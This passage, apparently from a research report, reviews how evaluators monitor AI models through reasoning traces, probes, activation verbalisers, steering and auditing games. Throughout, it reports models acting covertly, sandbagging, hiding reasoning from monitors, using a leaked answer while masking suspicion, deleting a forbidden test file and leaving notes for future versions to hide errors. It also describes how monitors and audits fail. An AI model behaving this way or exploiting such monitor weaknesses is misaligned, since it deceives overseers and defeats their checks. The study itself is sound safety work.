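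$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

The true share could be larger, because the hint may also have stopped the model from giving the answer in some runs where it otherwise would have. In this example, the hint could have caused anywhere from two thirds to all of the answers. Nobody can run the same attempt both with and without the hint, so researchers generally can't identify which outcomes the intervention caused, as *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out.

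*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a score that allows for this. It divides the share of these answers that the monitor flags by $R$ and caps the result at 1. If $R$ is two thirds, a monitor that flags half of the answers scores 0.75, and one that flags two thirds scores 1. If the hint caused all the answers, the second monitor has still missed a third of them, because a score of 1 requires flagging only as many answers as the hint can be shown to have caused.

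Chance can also make an intervention look stronger than it is. The *Beam Model Technical Report* addresses this by sampling 30 responses with the intervention and 30 without, and by using one set of responses to choose the questions and another to score the monitor. If the same responses were used for both, the researchers would tend to pick questions where the hint had seemed to work by chance, and those chance results would also affect the score.

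Researchers can test what the trace adds by comparing monitors that see only the trace, only the actions and final answer, or all three. Actions are enough when the harm is obvious, as when an agent wipes a database that nobody asked it to touch, but they are much less useful when the harmful action looks like an ordinary mistake, such as a line of code that leaves a security hole. For *Loss of Oversight* (2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at AISI interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, nonprofits and universities. Taylor's summary of the report describes the trace as the most informative signal that monitors currently have, and monitoring of actions alone as a minimum that isn't sufficient by itself. These are judgements about monitoring in general, and how much the trace adds in a particular setting depends on how much the actions already reveal.

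### What happened when researchers edited o3's reasoning

An evaluator who can read traces but not change them may notice that a model behaves better in runs where it writes that it is being tested. The remark may have caused the better behaviour, or the most artificial scenarios may both prompt the remark and give the model less reason to misbehave. Reading more traces from the same tests may not show which explanation is right.

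An evaluator with write access to the reasoning trace can keep the scenario fixed and change only the reasoning, as Apollo Research and OpenAI did with o3. According to Apollo Research, the rate of covert actions nearly doubled, from 13.2% to 24.2%, when the researchers removed reasoning about being tested, and fell by about a quarter, from 24.5% to 18.6%, when they inserted it.

This is much better evidence of cause than a correlation would be, because the researchers made the change themselves and the behaviour shifted as expected in both directions. It shows that, at least in those scenarios, what o3's trace contained about testing affected what o3 did next. It also suggests that an ordinary test could make o3 look better than it would be in real use. If o3 often suspected a test during evaluations but rarely did in real use, its rate of covert action in real use could be closer to 24%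 than to 13%.

The experiment is weaker evidence of what o3 "believed". Deleting a passage about testing may also delete other content, such as a reminder of the rules or a reason to be careful. The edited trace may also be unlike anything the model would have written, and that alone could change its behaviour. Deleting unrelated passages of similar length, and inserting neutral ones, would help separate these explanations. Even after the words are removed, the model may still represent the situation as a test, since it can do so without saying so in the trace.

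The sizes of the two effects are also hard to interpret. The starting rates, 13.2% and 24.5%, differ considerably, and Apollo Research doesn't explain why. The researchers may have inserted passages mainly into runs that had none, which would also explain why 24.5% is close to the 24.2% that followed removal. Apollo also gives no sample sizes, so readers can't work out the margin of error. o3 still acted covertly in 18.6% of runs after the insertion, so thinking about tests is far from a complete explanation of its behaviour.

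### Why a trace may leave out the reason

The value of a trace depends on whether the model needs it to reach its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, distinguishes two ways a model comes to think aloud. If someone asks an ordinary chatbot to explain its thinking, the explanation is subject to the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as its other replies. A reasoning model is trained to reason at length before it answers, and its trace can become part of the computation, with the model writing down intermediate results and then using them.

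That makes traces most informative about things the model can't do without them. A model may have to write out the steps to solve a long physics problem, but it may need no written reasoning to agree with a user's opinion, and its trace can go straight to arguments for the user's side. An evaluator therefore learns much less from finding no mention of flattery in 500 traces than from finding no mention of a step the model could hardly have skipped. The same researchers acknowledge that trace monitoring misses some misbehaviour.

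Training can also make traces less informative. If a developer penalises a model only when its trace mentions cheating on a task, the model can avoid the penalty equally well by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it.

Some numbers show how much this could matter. Say that a model cheats in 10% of runs, mentions it in 90% of those runs, and never mentions cheating when it hasn't cheated. A clean trace then leaves a 1.1% chance that the model cheated:

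$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9} \approx 0.011$$

If training cuts the rate at which the model mentions its cheating to 30%, without changing how often it cheats, a clean trace leaves a 7.2% chance that the model cheated. Each clean trace is then weaker evidence of good behaviour than before, but an evaluator who sees fewer admissions may conclude that the model has improved.

For this reason, Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers keep the most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training, so that this evidence remains an independent check. Developers don't always manage this. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, includes a heading about the exposure of Claude's reasoning to grading pressure. An outsider who has only the traces usually can't tell whether they were exposed to such pressure.

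### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI once presented its models' limited control over their reasoning traces as reassuring, in an article titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. A model that can't easily control what it writes in its trace will have trouble keeping incriminating things out of it.

Reasoning traces now offer less reassurance than they did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its trace and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could sandbag undetected and sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

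OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and a model that can hide something when told to may never do so unprompted. But *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a passage of the system card in which OpenAI reports declines in monitorability on its standard evaluations too, and describes tests in which nobody tried to change what the monitors saw. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card's description of the decrease as "substantial" and present "across most output token lengths", so shorter outputs probably can't explain all of it.

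In the same document, OpenAI reports no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking reasoning, and infers that evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour.

However, the fall in monitorability makes the flags hard to interpret, because their number depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor detects it. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour and 40% of Astra's, Astra would get half as many flags even if both misbehaved equally often. Nothing OpenAI reports shows that this happened, and Astra may well be better behaved. But using the flags as evidence of that requires an estimate of the detection rate that doesn't depend on the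 trace, for example from cases where the outcome alone proves what the model did.

A model that can control its reasoning trace is not necessarily harder to monitor. It might be able to change the style of its reasoning on request while still revealing what a monitor needs to know. Across the 12 models in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, the relationship between control and monitorability depended on what researchers asked the model to do to its trace and on which monitorability test they used. Evaluators should measure both control and monitorability.

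OpenAI itself concludes that it needs ways of auditing alignment that go beyond the trace.

### Reasoning and memory that people can't read

The discussion so far assumes that models reason in text, but a developer could build one that does more of its reasoning in its activations. A looped Transformer, for example, sends each token through some of its layers several times instead of once, so it does more computation for each token it writes.

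According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), OpenAI's use of this technique in Astra alarmed several AI safety experts. They feared that other companies would adopt the technique and take it further, until nobody could read the reasoning at all. They did not necessarily think that it had made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, argued that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

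*Loss of Oversight* had already raised this possibility in May, four months before Astra. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* warns that if models come to reason entirely in their internal state, overseers will lose one of their strongest sources of evidence. The experts AISI interviewed disagreed about whether such designs will become dominant.

Memory could also become harder to read. Today's AI agents mostly keep notes and message each other in text, so an investigator can read what an agent knew when it acted. Taylor's summary describes two ways this could change. Agents might store their memories as lists of numbers, or developers might let a model's weights keep changing between sessions. In the second case, the model an evaluator tested in March would differ slightly from the one customers use in June, and there might be no written record of what it had learned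 in between.

The report identifies more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. Its ratings are expert judgements about the period before AI systems fully automate AI research, and "likely" means a 55–75% chance. Interviews can't establish how fast any of this will happen. AISI also finds that existing methods largely work on today's systems. Taylor's personal view is that overseers can usually catch current models when they deliberately do something bad.

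The paper recommends that developers keep reasoning and memory in text where they can, and keep logs detailed enough to reproduce worrying behaviour. It also recommends that they state which properties of a model their safety claims rely on, and keep measuring those properties. Many developers don't routinely do this, so they could reuse a safety case that relied on one model's readable traces for the next model, even if its traces were no longer informative.

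---

This note is for the editor and is not part of the section. I did not use the text of *Monitoring Monitorability* (S9). The researcher reports that the tool marked the paper "not to be used" and asks you to decide, and I found no decision. The section describes the paper's tests through other papers that reuse them, so it lacks the paper's own results, including the comparison of monitors that read the trace with monitors that see only actions. The o3 figures are as Apollo Research reports them, and I have not checked them against the paper.

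## What do activations and weights add?

A reasoning trace contains only what a model writes. The model may also compute things it never writes, such as whether its user is probably a tester, and it may have abilities that appear in neither its trace nor its answers. An evaluator with access to the model's activations and weights can look for both.

### The probability of one reply

Suppose an evaluator is worried about one reply, which the model gives with probability 1 in 10,000. If she can only sample, she needs about 30,000 samples to see it three times on average, and she still has a 5% chance of not seeing it at all. If she does see it three times, she can estimate its rate only roughly, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 48,000 to 1 in 3,400.

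With token probabilities, she can skip the sampling. She feeds in the prompt followed by the reply, and the software returns the probability that the model gave to each token of the reply, given the text before it. If the prompt is $x$ and the reply consists of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, she multiplies:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

If the four tokens of a reply have probabilities 0.02, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, the reply has a probability of 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. An evaluator gets this from a single pass through the model, with no sampling error.

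However, the calculation covers only one wording. If the model could reveal a password in thousands of different sentences, she would have to think of them all and add up their probabilities, whereas sampling includes them automatically. In a reasoning model, the reply also depends on the trace before it. One pass gives the reply's probability after a single trace, so she has to sample many traces and take the average. This usually needs fewer runs than waiting for a rare reply, but not if nearly all of the probability comes from a few unusual traces.

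A model might also keep its misbehaviour rare on purpose, to get past tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), which describes the company's tests of that model, includes a check for this skill. Anthropic asked the model to take a harmless action 1% of the time and drew 4,000 samples in each of five settings, so the target was about 40 actions in each. The model took the action 18 times when the prompt suggested a way of generating randomness, twice when the prompt only contained a random identifier, and never in the other three settings. These results are somewhat reassuring about deliberately rare misbehaviour, but not about rare failures that nobody intends.

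### Looking for a concept with a probe

A probe tests whether a model's activations carry information about a chosen concept. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built probes for evaluation awareness in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta.

For their simplest probe, they wrote pairs of short exchanges asking the model whether it was going through an evaluation. The two versions were identical except that one ended with the option for "yes" and the other with the option for "no". They recorded the activations at that last token, averaged them within each group, and subtracted:

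$$d = \bar{a}_{\text{test}} - \bar{a}_{\text{deployment}}$$

The result, $d$, is a direction in the space of activations. To score a new prompt, they took the dot product of $d$ with the activations at each token (multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results) and averaged these values over the prompt. They then used a threshold on the score to classify the prompt as a test or real use.

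They repeated this with six sets of training data at each of the model's 80 layers, which gave 480 probes. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen test prompt above a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The simple probe scored 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction, 0.584 for the length of the prompt alone, and 0.682 for a probe trained on "yes" and "no" answers without the context. The simple probe had therefore picked up more than length or the difference between two words. Its score is probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the best layer using the same data they used to calculate the score.

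They then applied the probe to four sets of prompts that other researchers use to test models for deception. It classified 37% to 100% of the prompts as test-like, depending on the set.

Probing needs only read access to activations. It supports the claim that the activations contain information that separates tests from real use, but the model may never use that information. The probe also reacted to real users' maths questions that looked like benchmark problems, so it may partly detect the style of a prompt. Like any extra monitor, it helps only if it separates cases that the evaluator's other evidence doesn't.

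### Putting activations into words

A probe tests only for what its builder chose to look for. Anthropic has also developed activation verbalisers, which describe activations in ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) explains the method.

They start with two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives the activations from a single token, inserted into its prompt as if they were a word, and writes a short description. The second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the original activations. Training rewards the pair for getting close. If $h$ is the original list of numbers, $\hat{h}$ the rebuilt one and $\bar{h}$ the average over many tokens, the score is

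$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

A pair that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect pair would score 1. The trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Training rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor, whether or not they are true, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. The researchers looked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

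False details are a bigger problem. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. It got broad themes right more often than specifics, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. But the researchers could check only claims about the input text, because they had no text to compare with claims about what the model was thinking.

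Verbalisers are therefore most useful for suggesting explanations that someone can test in another way. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The verbaliser's descriptions suggested that, well before writing any Russian, the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led Anthropic to look for, and find, faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language. Those examples are the evidence for the explanation, and anyone with access to the training data can read them.

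An older tool, the sparse autoencoder, splits activations into "features", which researchers label by looking at the text that triggers them. Anthropic used it on an early version of Mythos Preview that had found the answer to its task in database records it had been told not to read. The model submitted the leaked number and widened its margin of error to avoid suspicion. Its written reasoning already showed this, but the features also suggested that the original search was an accident, because those associated with cheating became active only after the answer appeared.

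### What Mythos Preview recognised without saying so

Anthropic used a verbaliser to measure unverbalised evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview. It took transcripts from automated audits, in which another AI model puts Mythos Preview through invented scenarios, and removed those that openly mentioned testing. It then applied the verbaliser to the activations just before each of the model's replies, and a grader judged whether the resulting description mentioned a test. A separate grader checked the model's own text for mentions of a test.

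The two methods together found no awareness in 83.0% of turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4%, and some form of awareness in 7.6%. Apollo Research's main comparison is between the 6.5% of turns with unverbalised awareness and the 0.8% with verbalised awareness. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card, these figures exclude the 0.3% of turns that had both. An evaluator who read only the model's text would therefore have found awareness in 1.1% of turns, about a seventh of the turns where the two methods together found it.

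The same figures imply that the verbaliser misses a lot. The model wrote that it was in a test in 1.1% of turns, and the verbaliser clearly picked this up in only about a quarter of them. Anthropic read the activations before the reply began, so the model may have become suspicious only while writing. Either way, 6.5% could well be an underestimate.

The estimate could also be too high if the verbaliser raises false alarms. As a control, Anthropic read about 2,700 turns from its own staff's coding sessions and found signs of unverbalised awareness in seven (about 0.3%). But ordinary coding looks very different from the audits. In one audit, a user of an illegal marketplace asked the model to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused and discussed nuclear proliferation, while the verbaliser described a safety evaluation. A real request for uranium might produce the same description because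 it is strange. Anthropic acknowledges that false alarms may be more common in high-stakes conversations.

Anthropic also built a probe for evaluation awareness, but it was noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbaliser. The company has more confidence in transcripts that both methods flagged. In the system card for a later model, Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that evaluation awareness is still significant and not always verbalised.

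### Checking a reading that has no answer key

Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should affect that belief and checked whether the reading changed as expected. They made three comparisons using Claude Opus 4.6.

First, they compared 16 evaluations with real use. The verbaliser flagged 2 of 50 real coding transcripts, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of the 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those the model never wrote that it was in a test. Second, they pushed the model's activations towards or away from a pattern associated with testing. On all six evaluations where they tried both, the verbaliser's readings rose when they pushed towards the pattern and fell when they pushed away. Third, they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound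 more realistic, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone in a lab. Readings fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Each comparison has a weakness. Test prompts differ from real ones in format, so the verbaliser could be describing the format. Pushing activations towards "test" and then reading "test" from them shows that the verbaliser detects that pattern, but not that the pattern is a belief. Still, if all three comparisons came out as predicted, the readings would probably have something to do with whether the model recognises tests.

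The percentages are less reliable than the direction of change. The researchers took readings at 50 random tokens per transcript and counted the transcript as "aware" if any reading mentioned a test. If each reading had an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, this rule would flag 22% of transcripts that contained no awareness. The low rate in real coding sessions suggests that false alarms are much rarer than that, at least there. The rule can also miss obvious cases. In a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the verbaliser found less awareness than the model expressed in its own writing, because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the readings to compare evaluations with each other, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

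### Steering

Steering tests whether a pattern in the activations affects behaviour. The evaluator adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs:

$$a' = a + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A negative $\alpha$ suppresses the pattern. Steering resembles editing o3's reasoning trace, but it can also affect recognition that the model never writes down.

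Anthropic suppressed three activation patterns in an early version of Mythos Preview that represented being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. It suppressed them about as strongly as it could without making the model's output degenerate. Any disturbance might change the model's behaviour, so Anthropic also steered with unrelated directions for comparison, such as the difference between a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

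Suppressing the three patterns made the model write less about being tested and misbehave moderately more. The largest increase was in cooperation with people trying to misuse it. Deception rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even when steered, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. So recognising tests probably made this version look somewhat better than it was, but suppressing the patterns revealed no drastically worse behaviour. Anthropic didn't repeat the experiment on the final version.

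Steering results can be hard to interpret. Anthropic found a feature for "unsafe and risky code" that was active while the model searched for login credentials it had no permission to use. Weakening the feature made these searches less common because the model did its task normally. Strengthening it also reduced them, but because the model stopped and refused. An evaluator who had only tried strengthening the feature might have concluded that it protects against misbehaviour.

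### Searching with gradients

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether any text added to a harmful request would make a model comply. If the added text is 20 tokens long and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, she can change a single token in about two million ways. With black-box access, she has to guess which changes to try.

To use gradients, she first picks a target reply, such as one that begins by agreeing to help. She then computes how a small change in the numbers that represent each added token would affect the log-probability of that reply. This lets her estimate the effects of all two million swaps at once. The estimates are rough, because swapping one token for another isn't a small change, so she tests the most promising few hundred, keeps the best and repeats. With write access to activations, she could also change them directly to look for internal states that lead to failure,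 without having to find words that produce those states.

A successful search proves that a harmful input exists. A failed search is weaker evidence that none exists, but it is stronger than failed guesswork because it covers far more possibilities. Casper and colleagues likewise argue that surviving white-box attacks gives stronger assurance. Some results don't carry over to real users, who can type strange text into a chatbot but can't alter the model's activations.

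### Fine-tuning to bring out hidden abilities

An evaluator who can train the model further can test it for sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained a suspect model repeatedly on one transcript of a stronger model solving a single test problem, then gave the suspect model the whole test again. One example can't teach a model much physics or programming, so if the score jumps, the model probably had the ability already.

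The method gives false alarms when an honest model also improves, perhaps because the example shows it how to lay out an answer. One model the researchers knew to be harmless gained 10 percentage points on a set of reasoning tasks. In a test based on noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100% because the opponent always played the same way, so they could copy the moves from the example.

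The size of the jump also doesn't measure how much a model was hiding. On a set of hacking challenges, the training raised one sandbagging model's score by about 35 points, while the password that unlocked its hidden ability raised it by only 13. The score after training does show what someone else could get from the model with the same training. If the worry is misuse, that may matter more than whether the model was sandbagging.

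### Do auditors with deeper access find more?

In an auditing game, one group of researchers plants a flaw in a model and another group has to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to look for it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). With only four teams, the effect of access is hard to separate from the effect of skill. Researchers have since replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat the same search many times with different tools.

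Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran such a search on a version of Marks and colleagues' model. The model's training data included a made-up Oxford paper listing 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, the systems that score a model's replies during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide its reason for doing so. An agent succeeded if it discovered that the model had learned that its habits exploited flaws in the scoring.

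Agents with a verbaliser and ordinary conversation could win without seeing the training data, which earlier tools hadn't reliably made possible. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. However, agents that could search only the first stage of the training data did better than agents that could search all of it. The made-up paper was in the first stage, but agents with the full data mostly searched the later stages, where they expected the problem to be. Adding the verbaliser did not help agents that could search only the first stage.

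The verbaliser had some advantages in this game. It started as a copy of the flawed model, so its weights already held knowledge of the made-up paper. A verbaliser trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models. The researchers also changed the earlier grading rules to credit evidence from the model's internals, which seems fair but makes their results hard to compare with earlier ones.

#### The sandbagging game

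Taylor and colleagues, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, set a harder task. A red team prepared five models, two of which performed below their ability unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. It trained these two to imitate a much smaller model, and gave some of the five odd but harmless habits to cause false alarms. A blue team of three or four people had to decide which models were sandbagging.

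In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and run probes on activations, but it could not train the models or use gradients. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models.

| Model | What it was | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | Cleared (wrong) | Flagged (right) |
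| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking challenges only | Flagged (right) | Not flagged (wrong) |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switches language | Flagged (wrong) | Not flagged (right) |
| Baobab | Honest, overuses double negatives | Flagged (wrong) | Flagged (wrong) |
| Yew | Honest small model padded to look large | Flagged (wrong) | Flagged (wrong) |

The team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. It would have got three right by declaring every model honest. After the first phase it concluded that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy.

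Deeper access provided better evidence, but the team didn't always use it. In the first phase, probes for deception gave clearly higher scores on Cedar. The probes also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to act on the scores. In the second phase, training on a single example exposed Cedar. The same method would probably have exposed Oak, but the team ran out of time to try it on the hacking challenges. So 80 more hours might have helped more than another kind of access.

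The rules also favoured the probes, because the red team could train its models to fool transcript readers but not white-box detectors. Taylor and colleagues chose this rule to represent a developer that keeps such detectors out of training, so their results don't show how well probes would work on a model trained to evade them.

#### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools on a much larger scale. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They made four models for each behaviour, 56 in all. Two of the four learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from documents describing it. Within each pair, one model learned from examples of good concealment, and the other learned from both those examples and confessions marked as bad.

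An AI agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on every model with each set of tools. These are some of the overall results:

| Tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the inputs | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
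| Choosing how the reply begins, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any one of those three methods, without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. White-box tools helped most on the easiest group of models, which had been trained on documents and examples of good concealment. Across five white-box tools, the agent's average success rate on these models rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models that had also been trained on bad confessions, the white-box tools made the agent slightly less successful on average. Steering towards honesty did badly because steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed up these false leads.

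White-box tools sometimes made a large difference. One model was quietly sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and in 14 with an activation oracle, which is related to the verbaliser and answers questions about activations. But the agent also found it in 15 runs with the best black-box tools.

Casper and colleagues argue that white-box access allows much more scrutiny than black-box access alone. AuditBench shows that giving an auditor an extra tool can make the audit worse. An agent with a sparse autoencoder was investigating a model that cheated on coding tests. It saw features about the input and output format of programming problems, went on to ask general questions about puzzles, and never worked out what was wrong. This doesn't refute Casper and colleagues' argument, because someone with white-box access can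 also use every black-box tool.

AuditBench also uses "black-box" broadly. Its best black-box tools need control over the raw format of the model's input, which users of an ordinary chat product don't have. Three of the white-box tools read activations only on 50 general-purpose prompts, which may not have triggered behaviours that appear in narrow circumstances. A stronger agent, or one that could choose its own prompts for these tools, might do better with them.

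Results from the games are mixed. Deeper access lets auditors do things they can't do with prompts alone, such as fine-tuning a model that resists every prompt. Whether they find more also depends on their having enough time and being able to tell useful readings from noise. None of the games supports the view that prompting is enough for a model that someone has carefully trained to hide its abilities, such as Cedar, which looked innocent in every transcript.

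### When the tools find nothing

A probe may find nothing because it reads the wrong layer or targets a pattern that the model doesn't use. In the sandbagging game, the blue team checked its probes by telling each model to underperform and seeing whether the deception score rose. The score didn't rise for the model Oak, so the team rightly ignored those probes. Without this check, the team might have taken a low score as a sign of honesty. Similarly, when Mythos Preview deleted a test file it had been told not to modify, Anthropic's verbaliser repeatedly described worry about a grader, but its sparse autoencoder showed no sign of it. Anthropic suspects that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the relevant feature.

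Apollo Research argues that signals in activations are harder to suppress through training than outputs are. That is plausible, but Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers trained models to evade white-box detectors. So, as with reasoning traces, it matters whether the developer uses readings of the activations as a training signal. Anthropic reports that it never did so directly with its feature readings for Mythos Preview, though it sometimes fixed problems in training that the readings had revealed.

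How much a clean audit should reassure anyone depends on its detection power, the probability that it would find a flaw if the model had one. Let $\pi$ be the probability of a flaw before the audit and $d$ the detection power. If the audit never raises false alarms, the probability of a flaw after it finds nothing is

$$\frac{(1-d)\,\pi}{(1-d)\,\pi + (1-\pi)}$$

Suppose that $\pi$ is 10%. In AuditBench, the best tool found 86.6% of the flaws in the easiest group of models. At that rate, a clean audit lowers the probability of a flaw to about 1.5%. In the hardest group, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, which would leave the probability at about 8%. A clean audit could imply either probability, depending on whether a naturally occurring flaw is more like the flaws planted in the easiest group or those in the hardest.

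Nobody knows whether planted flaws are easier or harder to find than flaws that arise on their own. They may be easier, because narrow training changes a model's activations in a small and readable way. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that flaws which emerge gradually during ordinary training may be more spread out. But planted flaws may also be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues trained their models to underperform without reasoning about it, whereas a model that decided for itself to sandbag might reveal this in its reasoning trace, though it might also adapt its behaviour to avoid being caught.

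The evidence is also too limited for strong claims about reliability. The final sandbagging game had only two sandbagging models and one blue team. Even catching both models would have been compatible, at 95% confidence, with a method that catches only 22% of such models. AuditBench has many more models, but every one has a planted flaw, so it can't measure how often an auditor would accuse an innocent model. In the first phase of the sandbagging game, the blue team accused all three innocent models.

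## What can only the developer's records show?

When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, readings of its activations suggested a cause, but it took Anthropic's training data to prove it. A model's weights result from training but don't record the steps that produced them. An auditor can sometimes find remnants of the training data in a finished model, but finding none doesn't show that training was clean, because two quite different training histories can produce models that behave alike.

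The table lists five claims that evaluators cannot settle from a finished model alone, and the developer's records that could settle them if complete and accurate.

| Claim | What the finished model can show | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward deception | Whether the model deceives in tests | Training tasks, scoring code, and transcripts of training attempts with their scores |
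| No grader saw the reasoning trace | Whether traces look candid now | The exact input to each grader, and a log of what staff changed after reading traces |
| Earlier checkpoints did not misbehave | How the last checkpoint behaves | The saved checkpoints, or results of tests on them |
| Monitors cover most internal use | Nothing | Counts of all agent runs and of monitored runs |
| No serious incident has occurred | Whether the model could cause one | Incident reports, security logs and complete transcripts |

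Suppose two models both sometimes report that they ran a test when they didn't, one because it was trained on a few hundred bad examples and the other because many of its training tasks gave full marks to any report that sounded complete. The first model's developer can delete the examples, but the second's has to repair the tasks and probably retrain. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) draws this distinction for scheming, which means pursuing misaligned goals while hiding them from the developer. Apollo adds that a test shows only whether a model schemes in that test. To learn whether it schemed during training and was rewarded for it, someone has to read the training transcripts and their scores.

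If a grader read reasoning traces and marked down the alarming ones, a record of its inputs would show this. But Apollo also describes a slower process that doesn't require a grader to read traces, in which staff notice alarming reasoning, add training examples with nicer-looking reasoning, and continue training. After enough rounds, the effect is hard to distinguish from that of training against the trace directly. Only a log of the staff's decisions would reveal this process, and Apollo acknowledges that nobody yet knows how much of this pressure is acceptable.

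Earlier checkpoints matter because a problem can appear during training and no longer be visible by the end. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during training for its future versions to hide errors from users. An evaluator who received only the finished model might never have seen this.

Incident counts mean little without the monitoring figures. Suppose monitors cover 70% of a developer's agent runs and catch 80% of the serious incidents in those runs. A log with 10 incidents then suggests that about 18 occurred:

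$$\frac{10}{0.7 \times 0.8} \approx 18$$

Extrapolating from monitored runs to unmonitored ones assumes that the unmonitored runs are no riskier. A developer that monitors more will also record more incidents, so a short log may mean that the developer monitored little. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general described one well-known incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". Testing this allegation would require OpenAI's full log and a clear definition of an incident.

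### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR used non-public information of this kind to assess four developers for its Frontier Risk Report, which covers 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models and the raw reasoning traces. They also answered questions about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI agents, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each developer, agreed with each which non-public details it could disclose, and published a report on all four in May. Developers could withdraw silently before approving any disclosure, but they had no right to approve the public report.

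METR assessed companies instead of individual models because some of the risk comes from models that companies never release to the public. Its main finding was that internal agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from a company that was actively investigating, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

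METR asked whether agents had the means, the motive and the opportunity, and its answers depended on the developers to different degrees.

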